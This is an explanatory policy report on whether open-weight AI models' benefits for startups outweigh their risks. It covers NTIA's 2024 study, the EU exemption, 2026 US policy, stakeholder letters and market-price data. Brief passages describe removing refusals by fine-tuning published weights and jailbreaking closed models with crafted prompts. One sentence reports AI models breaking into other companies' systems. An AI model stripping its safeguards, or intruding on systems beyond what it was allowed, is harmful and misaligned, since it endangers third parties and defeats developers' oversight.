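# Do open-weight AI models' benefits for innovation and startups outweigh their risks?

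## What open-weight models are and how governments have weighed them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have released models this way, though not always their most advanced ones. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells or grants access to the model through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

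Startups like open-weight models because they are cheap to build on and no supplier can take them away. That permanence also worries critics, because a developer cannot recall a published model that turns out to help criminals. Governments have had to decide whether to restrict such releases, leave them alone or encourage them.

A model answers a question by running it through a very long calculation, and the weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. Training, the expensive part, sets the weights by adjusting them over a huge number of examples. For a language model, these amount to trillions of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Princeton and Stanford, estimates that the 3.3 million hours of chip time Meta used to train its Llama 2 series would cost about $6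 million at the cloud prices of February 2024. Anyone who downloads Llama 2 can use it without paying for that training.

### What users gain and what developers give up

A company that has a model's weights can run the model on its own or rented machines without sending its data to the developer. This matters most in fields such as healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules limit what a firm may share with outsiders. The company can also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own documents, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but only by the methods they support.

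Open weights also make it easier to change supplier. Several inference providers (companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access) can host the same weights, so a customer who dislikes one provider's price can move to another and keep the model. A startup that builds on a closed model can't switch suppliers this way. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that the supplier may even cut the startup off for competing with it.

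Once the weights are released, the developer cannot see what users ask, so it cannot spot someone writing malware and close the account. It also lacks the usage logs that closed developers use to improve their products. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot withdraw the old one. Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. How much control a developer loses depends partly on the model's size. A small model runs on a laptop, while the largest and most heavily used ones tend to need commercial data centres, and a company that hosts models there at least knows which ones it is running.

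Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can train the refusals away and share the altered copy. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts, and customers have weakened refusals through developers' own fine-tuning services. The developer of a closed model can respond by screening requests or mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. According to NTIA, these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

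Many people call such models "open source", using the term more loosely than it is used for software. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild the program, under a licence that permits any use. An AI developer can publish weights while withholding the training data, the full code and the training method, and can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, adopted one for AI. It requires the code as well as the weights, plus enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The difference matters, for example, to a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source, which requires the training data as well as the weights.

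### Marginal risk, and marginal benefit

Kapoor and colleagues focus on marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search already allow. For example, a model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads may add little risk if an encyclopaedia explains it too. They apply a six-step method to threats including automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

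1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams could use a model to find flaws faster.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers need one good flaw while defenders must cover all of them. Attackers also have automated tools already, including "fuzzers", which bombard a program with odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins.
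3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything, run the same detection tools on themselves, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. A closed developer can watch its users, but hunting for flaws is also ordinary security work, so it would struggle to tell the two apart.
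5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Language models had already extended the reach of one widely used fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malware does.
6. State the assumptions. Here they are that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models do not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

In February 2024, the researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions in the sixth step. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems. Those models were closed, so the incidents do not prove that open models add risk, but they are reason enough to redo the analysis.

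The same steps led to the opposite answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such fakes existed before open image models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people with no skill make pictures of a specific person, and many run on a phone or laptop, where no developer can enforce a rule. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the plausible defences hard to carry out. A single verdict on open models would obscure the difference between the two cases.

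Few studies have done the full exercise. The researchers checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. Those six are not necessarily wrong, but they cannot establish added risk on their own. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. It also points out that a comparison on release day misses what later fine-tuning may do to a model, and recommends predefined triggers for repeating the test.

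Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. The benefits, like the risks, should be measured by what the release adds to what is already available. If a rival has already published an equally good model, another release gives criminals little, but it also gives startups little, since they could have downloaded the rival's. The releases most likely to help new companies are those that offer something no open model yet offers, and for that reason they may also add the most risk. It is therefore a mistake to credit a new model with everything open models have done for startups while counting only the risk it adds.

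NTIA applied this rule to both risks and benefits, counting either as marginal only if open weights changed its size compared with closed ones and other technologies did not produce it equally. For policies restricting open weights, the risk or benefit also had to come from future models rather than those already public. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. Similarly, comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide cumulative change. Ten models, each slightly more capable than the last, might each appear to add almost nothing, even though the tenth would be quite different from what was available before the first.

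### The NTIA study of 2024

President Biden ordered the study in October 2023. NTIA, an agency of the Department of Commerce, received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. The report covered "dual-use foundation models", which Biden's order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

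NTIA compared three policies. The first was to restrict the publication of weights through bans, export controls, licences or staged release. This might keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rival states, but it would slow research, including safety research, and might push talent and investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. The second was to monitor the models continuously and build the capacity to intervene, at some cost to taxpayers and to the companies required to report. The third was to accept openness or promote it through subsidies or government purchasing. This would burden developers least but leave the government least able to detect emerging risks.

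The agency advised against restricting weights "at this time" and recommended monitoring instead, while keeping the option to restrict them later. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it declined to say whether open models brought more marginal risk than benefit overall. Officials were to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act when a model crossed one. They were to track, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones, because a restriction works best before an open model has the capability.

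This was a reasonable reading of thin evidence, but the plan had weak points, some of which NTIA acknowledged. Researchers mostly test models that are already out, so they may find proof of danger only after a release that nobody can reverse. The government also lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Size was a poor guide to which models deserved attention. The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people have used to create child sexual abuse material, has only 860 million parameters, far below the order's threshold.

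The agency was more sceptical about open weights' effect on competition than many of their advocates. It thought that open weights would help small firms build products but were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because developing a leading model still takes computing power that few companies can afford. It also saw a risk that having many open models could make the market look more competitive than it is.

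### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a licence that lets others use, modify and share the model. Publishing weights under a restrictive licence is not enough. Exempt developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a class based on capability. The act uses computing power as a rough measure of capability and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs to this class.

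France and Mistral had pushed for lighter rules. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations on general-purpose models themselves, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, then a few months old, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, since the act does bind model developers. In February 2024, soon after the political agreement, Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral's lobbying is better evidence of the company's interests than of how open weights affect European startups.

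### US policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, and that July his administration endorsed open weights. Its AI Action Plan described open models as valuable to startups, which can use them without depending on a closed supplier, and as a strategic asset because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. The plan left release decisions to developers and called on the federal government to create a supportive environment. In NTIA's terms, this was a move from the second policy towards the third.

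Security concerns returned on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, stresses in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval for a model.

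The resulting framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three anonymous people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption is for models made by US companies. Xinhua, also relying on unnamed sources, reports that an open-weight model could face review later if its capabilities increase sharply.

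The argument for the exemption is that open models still trailed the top closed ones, so testing the closed ones would give early warning of what open models might soon do, much as NTIA had recommended. The argument against it is that testing before release matters most when a release is irreversible. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, the developer can add filters or withdraw access, but neither remedy affects copies of published weights that people already have.

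Outsiders cannot check how officials weighed these points. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the range of models it covers was still unknown. The White House's August strategy for national security technology does not mention open weights, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, though a separate AI plan was still due. In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, but the announcement does not mention model weights. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance was pressing lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve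 access to open-weight AI models*.

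## What companies, investors and safety groups have argued

The Business Software Alliance had made much the same request in 2024, while NTIA was collecting comments for its study. It asked the agency not to restrict open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which summarises 31 of the comments. Nearly all the companies in that summary favoured open weights, but the initiative promotes open source and chose which comments to include, so they are not a fair sample of the 332 that NTIA (2024) counted.

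Many commenters also had money at stake. They may still be right, since firms that invest in startups or sell to them know things about startups' costs that officials do not. But their testimony is better evidence of why they want open models than of how much good the models do.

### The case for openness

NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the chapter of the agency's report that quotes the comments on business, estimates that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million. Few startups can pay that. Commenters argued that once a developer publishes a model's weights, startups can build products on the model without training one, keep customers' data on their own machines and change supplier if the price rises. More companies can then offer good AI products, and competition between them lowers prices. On this view, restricting open weights would hurt startups most because they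 have the least money.

The conclusion also depends on startups needing open access to the most capable models, which a security rule would be most likely to target. Commenters seldom stated this assumption.

Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates, told NTIA that computing power is the largest expense in AI development and that some AI startups spend more than 80% of the capital they raise on it. Engine took this figure from an article published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI startups. Engine says open-source software cut the cost of starting a software company by multiple orders of magnitude, and it expects openness to do the same in AI.

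The comparison with free software is probably too hopeful. Free software usually costs little to run, while a language model uses chip time for every answer. A startup that uses open weights avoids the cost of training a model but still has to pay for inference. The American Civil Liberties Union and its co-signatories told NTIA that open models would bring competition only if companies could host them at the scale they need.

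Inference costs reduce the share of revenue that startups can spend on engineering and sales. According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, these costs have pushed many AI startups' margins down to 45%, which leaves 45 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 80 cents at an 80% margin. A cheaper open model that does the job equally well widens the margin, and the threat of switching may lead closed developers to lower their prices. The venture firm calls a healthy supply of open models crucial for the startups it backs, and wider margins would also make its own holdings more valuable.

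IBM told NTIA that openness lowers the barrier to entry for large firms as well as small ones. It presumably had its own position in mind, since it was trying to catch up with the market leaders. Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024) counted IBM, Meta and startups among the winners from NTIA's report.

Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, reported that a growing number of startups were building on open models. a16z wrote in The Wall Street Journal that it had met thousands of startups doing so. These investors see more startups than almost anyone, so there is little reason to doubt that use was widespread. But the number of startups using open models does not show how much they gained from openness, because some could have built the same product on a closed model. Engine itself describes startups that license other companies' models, train specialised ones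 or combine several approaches.

The argument about data privacy is stronger. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models, listed medicine, government benefits and personal finance among the uses with strict privacy needs. The Center for Democracy and Technology noted that models small enough to run on a laptop or phone need no cloud provider. Much of the privacy benefit therefore comes from models well behind the frontier.

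Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also stressed the freedom to switch supplier, but accepts in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* that open weights alone will not secure lasting competition. One reason is that no rule obliges the large cloud companies to host open models, as the civil liberties groups pointed out, and they may favour their own. Bommasani and colleagues told NTIA that open models can increase competition among companies that build AI products but are unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing.

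In its own NTIA comment, a16z argued that open models increase competition in developing foundation models, as well as in using them, because developers without market power can take part. It also urged officials to be wary when AI companies warn about open models, since some of those companies want protection from competition. The same caution applies to a16z, whose *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes it as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. RAND, a policy research institute with less at stake, was more guarded. It told NTIA that whether open models keep a market competitive depends on how their cost and performance compare with those of closed models.

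Large companies can profit from openness without giving up their lead. NTIA said a firm that publishes a model may draw outside developers to its technology, get free improvements to its own systems and sell licences later. It cited press reports that Meta planned to charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2. In its comment, Meta stressed that wide access to American open models serves the national interest. A reporter asked Microsoft why it would support Llama 2 when the model might reduce OpenAI's value. A spokesperson replied that giving developers a choice of models would help keep Microsoft's cloud the place they go for AI work.

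Most of these parties wanted light rules. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, told the Justice Department that overly strict regulation stifles innovation by raising barriers. Engine wanted the government to regulate uses of AI and treat open and closed models alike, because breaking the law with either kind is illegal. Databricks, a data and AI company that had recently trained an open model, went furthest. It concluded that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish weights even at the frontier. It would instead place duties on companies that deploy highly capable models to consumers or in high-risk settings. Such rules can constrain a bank that uses a model to assess loans, but they do little to stop a criminal who runs a private copy.

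Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used platform for sharing models, thought that most risks of open-weight models resemble those of other software. It compared models built specifically for harm to malware, which a platform can remove. But it said open weights could be riskier than an API only if the misuse requires fine-tuning that the API does not allow, the closed developer can recognise malicious output automatically, and its safeguards withstand simple tricks such as jailbreaking. Closed models often failed the last condition in 2024, so criminals gained little by using open models instead. The marginal risk of open weights therefore grows as closed developers get better at stopping misuse, even if the open models do not change.

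### The reply from safety groups

Several groups that wanted limits on open weights accepted much of this. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, Withers (2024) said open weights allow closer outside research, products adapted to particular needs, self-hosting and less dependence on one provider. But Withers suggested discouraging the spread of the most advanced American models while encouraging the spread of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents.

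The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) takes a similar approach to biology. The center agreed that openness significantly benefits society, so it wanted narrow rules for models that make it substantially easier to create or revive a virus capable of starting a pandemic. It asked the government to consider export controls on such models if they appeared.

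Safety groups argue, roughly, that a mistaken release is permanent because nobody can recall published weights. A developer that wrongly holds a model back can still publish it later, though the delay would hurt any startup that needed it sooner. The worst harms, such as deaths in an engineered epidemic, would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Those people would gain nothing from startups' lower costs, and the developer and the startups may never pay for the loss. The groups also argue that startups can get most of what they want from models too weak to cause such harm, so a government could keep a few dangerous models from release and preserve most of the economic benefit.

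Advocates of openness often reply that open-source software became safer because many people could inspect and repair it. Withers accepted this for ordinary software, where a flaw endangers the users and publishing the code helps someone fix it. With a powerful model, some of the danger comes from the users, and publishing the weights makes it easier for them to remove the safeguards. Weights are also much harder to read than code, so although researchers can learn a great deal from them, they cannot find and fix a dangerous ability the way a programmer fixes a bug.

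The claim that most of the benefits come from models below the dangerous level is harder to defend, because nobody knows exactly where that level is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risks, thought that the models of 2024 probably posed no such risk but that later ones might. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) adds that no reliable method can predict a model's capabilities before training or rule out unexpected ones afterwards. This is a reason for caution, but it also makes a narrow rule hard to write, because if no test can clear a model, there is no obvious point at which the restriction should stop.

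In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, mainly recommends better forecasting of when highly capable AI will arrive and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The restriction faces the same difficulty, because it will be only as precise as the government's ability to tell which models are high-risk.

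The evidence at the time gave the safety groups limited support. The Johns Hopkins center acknowledged that small studies had found that AI models gave people planning biological attacks no statistically significant advantage over web search. It argued that current models were a poor guide to later ones and that the government should prepare in advance. Safety groups have interests too, because research centers gain funding and attention when officials worry about the dangers they study. But they don't sell models, and the Johns Hopkins center's admission about the studies weakened its own case.

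RAND suggested structured access as a partial solution, which gives users controlled access to a model without making its weights widely available. It thought this could provide many of the benefits of openness with less risk. This may work well for researchers who want to test a model, but it is less attractive to a startup, which would still depend on the developer's permission and price.

### The 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

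Withers had expected rising costs and growing secrecy to make it harder for open models to keep up with closed ones. But in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The 2024 comments had treated China mainly as a possible beneficiary of American releases, but now American companies were using Chinese models. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the investor a16z says that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and worries about the influence this gives the suppliers.

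The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs it suspected of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Closed developers stood to gain from closer scrutiny of their open rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said this could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies.

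On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against "premature restrictions" on open models. They included a16z, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Y Combinator, which had all commented in 2024. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that Microsoft organised the letter, and he counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run open models and to those that run closed ones, also signed.

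The signatories repeated the economic argument made in 2024 and added a security argument. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models warrant targeted legal remedies.

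The signatories wrote that open weights let organisations keep the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. This argument also helps the case for restrictions, because if most work needs only modest models, a rule confined to the most dangerous ones would cost the economy less than the letter implies. Startups whose products depend on frontier performance would still lose something, and the letter contains no estimate of how many there are.

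OpenAI and Google abstained at first, then signed the letter over the following weekend. OpenAI already had an open model. Shortly before it signed, a spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" but wanted it to sit within a national framework, which OpenAI had not described in detail. The spokesperson also said that progress in Chinese open models was no argument against openness. Signing required little of a closed developer, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish their best models and does not define "premature", so the signature is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about the risks.

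Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He wrote that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

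Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he feared that an attacker with a capable model might move quickly, while defences take years to develop and distribute. He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

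Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The accusation has some merit, because chip controls and limits on distillation would slow the makers of cheap models that compete with Anthropic's. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which would have protected the company more directly. Whether his argument about attackers and defenders is right also depends on evidence unrelated to Anthropic's profits.

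Mandatory tests would formally treat open and closed models alike, but they would probably burden open developers more. An open developer cannot rely on filters and monitoring, so it would have to remove a dangerous ability from the model, or at least make it very hard to recover. Supporters of the tests think this burden reflects a real difference in risk. A startup waiting for the next open model would see it as the barrier that a16z and Engine warned about in 2024.

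The two sides disagree most about when evidence is needed. The signatories wanted the government to act only after harm had been demonstrated, while Amodei wanted tests to settle the question before a model is released. Waiting for proof of harm is harder to defend when a release cannot be undone, but tests would also have to cover developers outside the United States. Amodei accepted that effective testing would need China's participation, and thought limited cooperation was possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

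## What market data and studies of firms show about the benefits

Economists have begun to check the industry's claims about cost against sales data. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles and what each provider charges. There is less research on startups. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, found few studies of their economic impact and inferred the likely benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

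### Prices and use in 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, covering just under 1% of the inference market. Nagle holds posts at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned about $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the Chinese company that earned the most from open models, took in $76,000.

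The average price of open models, weighted by use, was about 84% lower than that of closed models, mainly because inference providers competed with one another. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3, and each could set its own price. Five offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

The gap in measured ability was much smaller. On GPQA, a benchmark (standard test) of graduate-level science questions, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones. Nagle and Yue also measured how long open models took to catch up, counting the weeks until an open model matched each week's best closed-model score. On GPQA, the average wait fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Across benchmarks, open models usually caught up within three to six months.

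*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, found that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. For a startup choosing between two equally capable models, this figure is more useful than the 84%, which compares all open models with all closed ones, whatever their ability. Both studies rely on OpenRouter data, so they are not independent. Demirer and colleagues also found that the price of a given level of capability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open models probably contributed, but better chips and more efficient closed models would have lowered prices without them. Firms moved to more capable models as prices fell, according to a passage from the article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

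### The savings that buyers did not take

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much buyers would have saved by switching to open models that had higher benchmark scores and lower prices. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for such alternatives to every closed model in use. For example, the Chinese model Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price. Several open models often qualified, so the economists ran the calculation three ways, choosing the highest-scoring model, the cheapest, or the one with the best score for the money. They moved all of the closed model's tokens to the open one and recorded the difference in cost. They did this for four benchmarks.

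In the median case, buyers could have cut their spending by 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied this percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion world market for inference in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion in missed savings. Other matching rules and market-size estimates produce figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The economists also estimated how much more users of open models would have paid if they had instead bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The extra cost came to between $350 million and $1.23 billion, or 1% to 3.5% of the market. This smaller figure is closer to the marginal benefit of open models, because it compares them with the closed models already on sale. The $24.8 billion is what buyers might gain if they all chose by price and benchmark score.

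Many buyers may have had good reasons not to choose a cheaper open model. Benchmarks do not always measure how often a model makes things up, how safely it behaves or whether its style suits a company's customers. A large supplier also offers a contract and someone to hold liable. A firm that has tuned its software to one model's habits may have to redo that work if it switches. Nagle and Yue list these as possible explanations, along with ignorance of cheaper models, but cannot tell how much each one matters. Some organisations they spoke to wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors.

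Buyers seem to choose a model largely for reasons other than price, then shop around for the cheapest host. *State of AI* (2026), a study OpenRouter produced with a16z, found that across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared hosts of the same model in a working paper and found that a 10% lower price was associated with slightly more than 10% more use.

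Nagle and Yue's method probably overstates the savings that buyers missed. They tested one benchmark at a time, so an open model could count as better because it answered science questions well, even if it was worse at conversation. They also assumed the open model would use as many tokens as the closed one it replaced, but models differ widely in token use. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) cites tests in which the open model Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, compared with a median of 63 million across models. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers could have made some of the same savings by moving to newer closed models. Much of the $24.8 billion would also have been a transfer from AI companies to their customers, so it does not measure a gain to the economy as a whole.

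The estimate of what users actually saved is probably too low. The data leave out fine-tuned models and models that companies run on their own machines, although customisation and privacy are among the main reasons to want open weights. They also leave out what developers learn from one another's published models. Nagle and Yue think open models probably held down the prices of closed ones, in which case users would have paid more for closed models without them. Nobody has measured these benefits well enough to add them to the total.

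### How buyers changed in 2026

Open models gained ground quickly in 2026. The investor Tunguz reported that their share on OpenRouter was much higher by June. Vercel, which hosts websites and routes its customers' requests to AI models, published its July figures in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported Vercel's August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. Blake (2026) gave shares from Databricks' index, which draws on traffic from thousands of companies, in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

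| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69% | – | Tunguz |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Databricks, July 2026 | 7.3% | – | Blake |
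| Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | – | Blake |

By October, open models' share of tokens at Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). The rise appears on three services with different customers, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one of them. But companies that use a routing service can change models more easily than most companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. Vercel's July figures count only four developers as open-weight, all Chinese.

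Spending has moved more slowly. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the money spent through Vercel but handled only 30% of the tokens. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, though they may still have to adjust their prompts and test the results, so the difficulty of switching explains less of this gap than it might elsewhere. Many customers seem to think closed models are worth the price for harder work.

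They also pay more for open models that can do such work. Nearly all the growth in open models' share of spending at Vercel in July came from Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, whose tokens cost more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was therefore 29% cheaper, but it ran at about half the speed. A startup that needed the strongest open model in mid-2026 saved far less than the 90% that Demirer and colleagues found.

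Companies often try open models without putting them into products. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The challenges respondents named with open models included infrastructure or computing costs (27%) and poor performance (17%). Mozilla attributes the gap in production use to a lack of good deployment tools. Mozilla promotes open source, so it had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

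### What open releases did to established companies

If open models threaten the leading AI companies, investors should react when a strong one is released. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, apparently because investors thought cheaper AI would need fewer chips.

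Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, much closer to its American rivals' prices. Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%. The heaviest losses Taboga reports were at two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu AI, which fell 35%, and MiniMax, which fell 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet publicly traded, fell 5% and 1.8%, respectively.

These figures don't show what open weights caused. Both periods fell in earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. For this reason, Taboga treats the price changes as descriptive. Also, when Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, it had scheduled the release of the weights but not yet released them, so investors may have been reacting mainly to a strong new competitor.

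Open models took most of the growth in token use on OpenRouter between January 2025 and July 2026, but established companies kept growing too. Weekly use of closed models from the four leading American developers rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, while their share of all tokens fell from 64% to 23%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

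Taboga argues that model weights are only one part of the service customers buy. Customers also want software that connects the model to their files, up-to-date information, fast and reliable servers, and a contract. Publishing weights provides none of these. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked enough computing capacity. Taboga thinks open models shift profits within the industry more than they eliminate them, and that companies selling little besides a model are most at risk.

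### Whether startups gain

Some startups face that risk too. A strong open model helps startups that build products on other firms' models but hurts those trying to sell models of their own. The overall effect depends on how many there are of each kind, and none of these studies gives that number.

Inference providers have benefited most clearly. Demirer and colleagues (2025) counted 27 of them on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them serving mainly open models. The number of model developers also rose, from 43 to 85. Some of these companies may have already existed and only joined OpenRouter as it grew. Competition between providers also keeps prices down, which helps customers but reduces the providers' margins.

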